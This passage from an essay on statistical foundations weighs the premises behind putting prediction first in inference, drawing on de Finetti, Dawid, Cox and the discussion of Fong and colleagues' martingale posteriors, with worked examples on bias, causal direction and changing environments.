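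If the order of the examples has no meaning, averaging the model's forecasts over several random orders reduces the effect of order. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average.

A good score is enough for someone who only wants the next forecast. It is less reassuring for someone who plans to simulate from the model, either to explore in a bandit problem or to infer a parameter, because whether a forecaster's errors keep the same sign can then matter more than their size. The forecaster with a constant bias of 0.01 loses only 0.00005 nats per forecast, or less than 0.05 nats over the 900 values that take a data set from 100 to 1,000, which is too little to detect in any realistic comparison of scores. Yet the bias has the same sign at every step, so a long enough simulation moves the estimate by a full posterior standard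 deviation. The wobble is much larger, but it changes sign at every toss, so it has almost no effect on the long-run share of heads.

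## The argument for putting prediction first, premise by premise

Whether a good forecasting score is enough depends on what we want from statistics. The case for putting prediction first rests on four premises:

1. We can check only statements about observables.
2. Models are rarely true, so there is often no true parameter to recover.
3. Decisions depend on parameters only through predicted consequences.
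4. Past one-step-ahead accuracy is evidence of future accuracy.

The conclusion is that we should both define and judge inference by prediction. The premises come from different people, some of whom would not accept the whole conclusion.

### Checking statements about observables

De Finetti held the most radical version of this premise. Fong and colleagues recount that he considered parameters "metaphysical" and wanted probability statements only about observables. In Fortini and Petrone's account, he assigned probabilities to parameters as an intermediate step, "just a tool" for getting from past observations to predictions. Fong's slides give a practical version of the premise, which is that we eventually see the data a forecast is about but never the parameter a prior is about.

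Dawid combines de Finetti's view with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must make predictions that observation could contradict. Dawid separates an "intellectual" universe of theories and symbols from a physical universe that we know only through observations, and places probability in the intellectual one. Popper, however, came to believe that each toss of a coin has a physical propensity to land heads. Dawid objects that this theory fails Popper's own test, because no conceivable measurement could determine the propensity of a single toss.

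The same difficulty affects forecasts. A 70% forecast of rain is about an observable event, but neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes it. We can only check a run of such forecasts, and we can likewise check a claim that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 against a run of tosses. So we can check a statement about a parameter, but only through what it implies about observables.

The main objection is that many parameters have a meaning outside any one model. Physicists have estimated the same speed of light by several methods, each with its own statistical model. Suppose one instrument reads 20 km/s too high, apart from small random errors. An analyst with the wrong value for the speed of light can still forecast that instrument's next reading very well, and more readings from it won't reveal the mistake. A second instrument without this bias would reveal it, because the analyst's forecasts of its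 readings would be too high. Prediction can therefore test a physical constant, but only if we use the constant to predict more than one kind of observation.

A treatment effect, such as the difference in average recovery time between treated and untreated patients, also makes sense whether or not recovery times follow a normal distribution. Holmes (2025) recalls that Stephen Walker raised the general issue with him in 2009, asking how we should update beliefs about a parameter "not necessarily indexing a likelihood function".

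Fong and colleagues answer the objection by using a loss to define the parameter from the whole population, which requires no true model. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions”*, point out that this idea was a cornerstone of a 1922 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. They were surprised that Fong and colleagues had not made the connection.

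This answer works best for finite populations, such as the 10,000 voters in the earlier polling example, because somebody could finish the count, while nobody can observe an infinite population. Under de Finetti's theorem, the long-run share of heads exists with probability one, but Dawid stresses that this is the analyst's own probability. Someone with exchangeable beliefs must believe that the limit exists, but their belief doesn't guarantee that the physical coin has one. Dawid adds that exchangeability itself is physically untestable. If we apply the premise strictly, a parameter that depends on an endless sequence is no more observable than the one it replaces.

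### Predictive rules and hidden priors

Fong and colleagues presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 2022, and contributors to the published discussion tested some of the paper's other reasons for starting with observables. One reason was that analysts would no longer need priors on parameters that may have no real-world interpretation.

Rossell, in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, replied that the method isn't prior-free, though he acknowledged that Fong and colleagues never claimed it was. Dividing the posterior by the likelihood gives the implied prior, and he did this for two examples with 100 observations each. For a fair coin, the implied prior put little probability near 1/2. For normal data, it was centred on the sample mean, so it depended on the data, even though a prior is supposed to be set before seeing them.

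We can reproduce the second result with the plug-in normal rule from the section on martingale posteriors. After ten observations with variance 1, that rule gives a posterior variance of about 0.095, while the likelihood alone has variance 0.1. Dividing the posterior by the likelihood gives the implied prior. For normal densities, this means subtracting the reciprocals of the variances, which gives about 10.5 − 10 = 0.5. The implied prior is therefore roughly N(sample mean, 2), and its variance is nearly the same at any sample size. It carries only about as much information as half an observation, so it hardly affects the posterior. But its center shifts whenever new data change the sample mean, and Rossell notes that updating is then no longer coherent. He also warns that such priors could distort Bayes factors, which are sensitive to the prior.

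In Rossell's experience, priors on parameters are often easier to choose than predictive distributions. In regression, a prior on the coefficients implies a prior on R², the share of the outcome's variance that the covariates explain, and non-statisticians can readily judge whether that is plausible. For example, with one covariate of variance 1, noise of variance 1 and a N(0, 100) prior on the coefficient, the median absolute value of the coefficient is 6.7, which gives an R² of 0.98. A scientist who expects a weak relationship would reject this prior. A defender of the predictive view can fairly reply that R² describes how well we could predict the outcome, so the scientist is already reasoning about observables. But this supports checking a prior through its predictions, not doing without a prior.

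Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo were more sympathetic in *A discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions” by Fong, Holmes and Walker*. They praised the paper for treating observable but unseen quantities as the source of all statistical uncertainty. Their main concern was that the result can depend on the order of the data even when the order means nothing. They suggested looking for prediction rules that ignore order at any fixed sample size, even if the rules for different sample sizes don't together define one infinite exchangeable sequence.

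Draper and Guo questioned Fong and colleagues' sharp distinction between Bayesian and frequentist uncertainty. They state a theorem that, as the data set grows, samples from the ordinary bootstrap become indistinguishable from samples of the same size from a Bayesian posterior with almost no prior information. They report that the approximation is already good with 25 observations. This is a problem for the first premise, because if uncertainty from unseen data and uncertainty from repeated sampling lead to nearly the same numbers, observations can hardly show which account of uncertainty is right.

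### False models and true parameters

Dawid goes furthest in doing without true models. He thinks that every theory we devise may eventually fail a test, and that a thorough falsificationist can drop the concept of truth altogether. Geisser made an exception for quantities like the speed of light. Fortini and Petrone warn that a common way of writing de Finetti's theorem can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. The two-cluster example in the section on predictively oriented posteriors shows the danger, because the ordinary posterior concentrated on a value with few data points near it.

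However, a model can be wrong in some respects and right in others. Cox (1978), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference*, calls the parts of a model that define what the scientist or engineer directly cares about its "primary aspects". If recovery times are skewed, a normal model for them is false, but the difference between the two group averages is still a real quantity, and the normal model estimates it reasonably well in large samples. So even if most models are false, it doesn't follow that most parameters have no true value. The premise is most convincing for quantities like the weights of a neural network, which have no meaning apart from the network.

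A different objection is that a false model may predict better than the true one. The statistician Galit Shmueli made this point in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), which distinguishes models that test a causal explanation from models that forecast new observations. An explanatory model should represent the theory accurately, so it needs low bias. A predictive model can accept some bias in return for less estimation error, because

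expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Suppose a treatment raises an outcome from a known baseline of 0 to an average of 0.1, with noise of variance 1. After 25 treated patients, a forecaster who predicts the next outcome using their average has an expected squared error of 1.04, with 1 from the noise and 0.04 from uncertainty in the average. A forecaster who assumes the treatment does nothing has an expected squared error of 1.01, with 1 from the noise and 0.01 from ignoring the effect. Assuming no effect gives better forecasts until there are 100 patients, even though the assumption is false. A good score for the "no effect" model before then is therefore no reason to conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

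A Bayesian can reply that these aren't the only options, and that we can predict well without declaring the effect zero. With a N(0, 0.01) prior on the effect, the posterior mean is a fifth of the sample average, and the expected error is 1.008, which is lower than with either option.

Even so, forecasting scores are an inefficient way to detect small effects. After 400 patients, the average outcome is typically two standard errors above zero. But a forecaster who always predicts the true mean, 0.1, has a squared error only 0.01 lower per patient, on average, than one who always predicts 0. That difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it takes about 1,600 patients for the first forecaster to lead by two standard errors. A health service treating millions of people may care a great deal about an effect this small, even though it barely changes the forecast for any one patient.

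### Decisions and predicted consequences

The premise about decisions has a short mathematical justification. Let u(a, y) be the value of outcome y after action a. If we choose the action with the highest expected value, we compare

∫ [∫ u(a, y) p(y | θ, a) dy] π(θ | data) dθ = ∫ u(a, y) p(y | data, a) dy

The parameter θ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so two analysts with different posteriors but the same forecast for every action will make the same choice.

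Petrone similarly argues in her slides that models may convey valuable information but are one link in a chain from past observations to the next one, so we should think about their properties in terms of their effects on prediction. Fortini and Petrone trace this outlook to the decision-theoretic foundations that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage gave Bayesian statistics. They also write that parameters may be interpretable and that inference is a core problem, so they give prediction priority in the foundations rather than in every analysis.

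Cox doubted that most statistical work is about choosing an action. In his view, a major contribution of statistics is "presenting the evidence in incisive form for discussion", especially before a single major decision. He also thought that formulating the options and values is often harder than combining them. For example, regulators, doctors and patients may all read the same drug trial report but have different options and priorities. The report can't list every forecast they will need, but it can give them an estimate of the treatment effect and its uncertainty.

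The natural reply is that the estimate is useful to these readers because it helps them predict what will happen if they approve, prescribe or take the drug. This reply preserves the premise and also gives a reason to keep estimating parameters, since one number with a margin of error can convey many forecasts.

### Two causal models with identical forecasts

Causal questions are harder. Suppose X and Y each follow a N(0, 1) distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. In one theory, X causes Y, and Y equals 0.8X plus noise with variance 0.36. In the other, Y causes X, and X equals 0.8Y plus noise with the same variance. Both theories imply the same joint distribution.

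The two theories therefore get the same log score on any data, not only on average. For example, when X = 2 and Y = 1, the theory that X causes Y scores 2.92 for X and 0.91 for Y given X, a total of 3.83. The theory that Y causes X scores 1.42 for Y and 2.41 for X given Y, which also totals 3.83.

The theories predict different outcomes if somebody intervenes. The following table adds a theory in which a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation.

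| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y if we observe X = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of Y if we set X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of X if we set Y to 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Suppose setting X to 2 costs £1 and each unit of Y is worth £1. The intervention gains 60p on average if X causes Y, and loses £1 if either of the other theories is true. A perfect record of forecasting passive data doesn't help us decide whether to pay for it.

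Defenders of the premise can reply that predictions under intervention are predictions too. The claim that Y will average 1.6 if we set X to 2 concerns observable outcomes, and the formula for decisions already uses a forecast for each action. Experiments would soon test the claim. If X does cause Y, each trial with X set to 2 adds an average of 1.47 nats of evidence for that theory over the theory that Y causes X, so four trials typically give odds of about 360 to one.

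But the data for such a test have to come from experiments, or the analyst has to add assumptions. Knowing that X always happens before Y would rule out Y as the cause, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause. If the relationship is linear, the noise isn't normal and there is no common cause, the two causal directions imply different joint distributions, so forecast scores on passively observed data can separate them. That conclusion depends on all three assumptions, which passive forecasts alone can't establish.

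This is a difficulty for the idea that all uncertainty comes from missing observations, because even endless passive pairs would leave the direction unknown. The missing observations would have to include the results of experiments that nobody may ever run. The difficulty isn't a reason to prefer the posterior, since a Bayesian who gives the two directions even odds will still have even odds after a million passive pairs. Rossell raises a related point about regression. If the analyst keeps adding terms to the model as data arrive, so that coefficients always far outnumber observations, uncertainty about the coefficients can remain however much data there is. Fong and colleagues assume that it disappears once we have seen all the observations.

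Dawid accepts causal models but wants to test them the same way as other probability models. He prefers a decision-based approach, which he describes as a straightforward extension of ordinary probabilistic modelling. He is more suspicious of theories about potential responses, the outcomes that the same patient would have with and without a treatment. He considers some statements in these theories undoubtedly metaphysical.

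For example, suppose half the treated patients in a large trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment might affect nobody, or half the patients might recover only with it and the other half only without it. If each patient can receive only one option and nothing observable separates the two kinds of patient, no experiment can distinguish these theories, and they give every doctor the same forecasts. A strict defender of prediction would say that the difference has no scientific content. A court deciding whether a drug harmed a particular person can't dismiss it so easily, because it has to consider what would have happened if that person hadn't taken the drug.

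### Changing environments and induction

Anyone who chooses a forecaster by its record treats past accuracy as evidence of future accuracy. Fong and colleagues do this when they tune their copula rule with accumulated scores. Fortini and Petrone explain that Bayesians build the same idea into their probabilities, usually by judging the observations exchangeable.

This judgement assumes that the future will resemble the past, which a sceptic would question. David Hume argued that any justification for this assumption must itself rely on it. Dawid doesn't claim to have an answer. He describes Popper's approach as taking Hume seriously but deciding to "get on with the job and hope for the best". On this view, surviving tests doesn't prove a theory, and we can only hope that it stays useful for a while. Of the four premises, Dawid offers the least support for this one, although his prequential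 approach is the most natural way to apply it.

The sticky coin illustrates the problem. One forecaster always gives probability 0.9 to a repeat of the last toss. Another does the same for the first 1,000 tosses, then gives probability 0.9 to a change. After 1,000 tosses their records are identical, so any scoring rule gives them the same score. We prefer the simpler rule for reasons we had before seeing any tosses.

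Suppose the coin does change after toss 1,000. By then, the forecaster who always expects repeats is about 368 nats ahead of one who says 1/2 every time. After the change she loses about 1.39 nats per toss to that rival, so her lead disappears after about 265 more tosses. Until then, she still ranks first by accumulated score, although she has become the worse forecaster.

Methods that allow for switching can react much faster. With the slowly decreasing priors from the section on cumulative scores, a plan to switch rules at toss 1,000 has a prior penalty of about 15 nats. From then on, expecting changes gains about 1.76 nats per toss over expecting repeats, so the plan makes up for its penalty in about nine tosses. This works only if the list includes the right replacement rule. The guarantee for mixtures limits how far the analyst falls behind the listed models, but those models may all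 predict badly.

Estimating parameters doesn't avoid the problem either. A posterior from the first 1,000 tosses would give an equally confident and equally wrong forecast of toss 1,001. But an analyst who understands the mechanism may know which relationships are likely to hold after a change. Suppose again that X causes Y, and that the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. Forecasting Y as 0.8X still has an error variance of 0.36. Forecasting X as 0.8Y had the same error variance before the change, but now has an error variance of 0.75, and the best multiplier has risen from 0.8 to 1.10. Nobody could have told from the earlier scores which forecast would keep working. This is a strong reason for a forecaster to care about explanation, even if she only wants forecasts.

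Cox says the standard arguments for coherence apply at one moment, so Bayesians don't have to keep their priors when the data show something entirely unanticipated. In such cases he thinks incoherence over time is "positively to be encouraged". This agrees with Dawid's earlier worry that a coherent forecaster has no way to respond to persistent miscalibration.

### The weak and the strong conclusion

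The premises can support a weak conclusion and a much more demanding one. The weak conclusion is that we should check every inference by its forecasts, whatever its purpose. It needs the premise about observables, but only in the modest form that statements about parameters have observable implications. That premise is enough when a check fails, because bad forecasts count against a theory whatever happens later. To rely on a successful check, we also need past accuracy to be evidence of future accuracy. The weak conclusion doesn't require the premise that models are false or the premise about decisions, so someone who believes their model is true can accept it too.

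Most people in this debate could accept it. One of Petrone's requirements for a predictive rule is "Check prediction with facts!" Cox rejected the view that self-consistency is enough and wanted statistics to address the relation between data and the external world. He preferred to judge a method by how it would perform in hypothetical repetitions, which goes beyond the record of forecasts, but he would probably not have objected to checking that record too.

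The strong conclusion, that good prediction should replace the posterior as the goal of inference, needs all four premises. If models were usually true, the posterior would already give the best forecasts under the log score, so there would be little reason to change the goal. If parameters mattered for anything other than predicted consequences, we would lose something by giving them up. Without some link between past and future accuracy, we couldn't tell which method will predict best.

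The premise about decisions is the hardest to make both plausible and useful. It is plausible if "predicted consequences" include the results of interventions, readings from other instruments and outcomes in new environments. But then a score on one passive sequence measures only part of the goal. The strong conclusion, that models should be judged by their one-step-ahead scores, is most convincing when the user will keep facing the same kind of forecast, as in predicting electricity demand or compressing text, and doesn't need to know a network's true weights. The conclusion is unconvincing for a drug trial, which is meant to find out what an intervention does.

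Fong and colleagues accept only part of the strong conclusion. They define inference through a predictive rule, but they still want a distribution for a parameter and use their forecasts to obtain it. Fong's slides also give a practical reason for keeping likelihoods and priors, which is that structure, such as patients grouped within hospitals, is difficult to build directly into a predictive rule. An analyst with such data can write down an ordinary Bayesian model because it is the easiest way to produce sensible forecasts, then keep or discard it according to how well it predicts.
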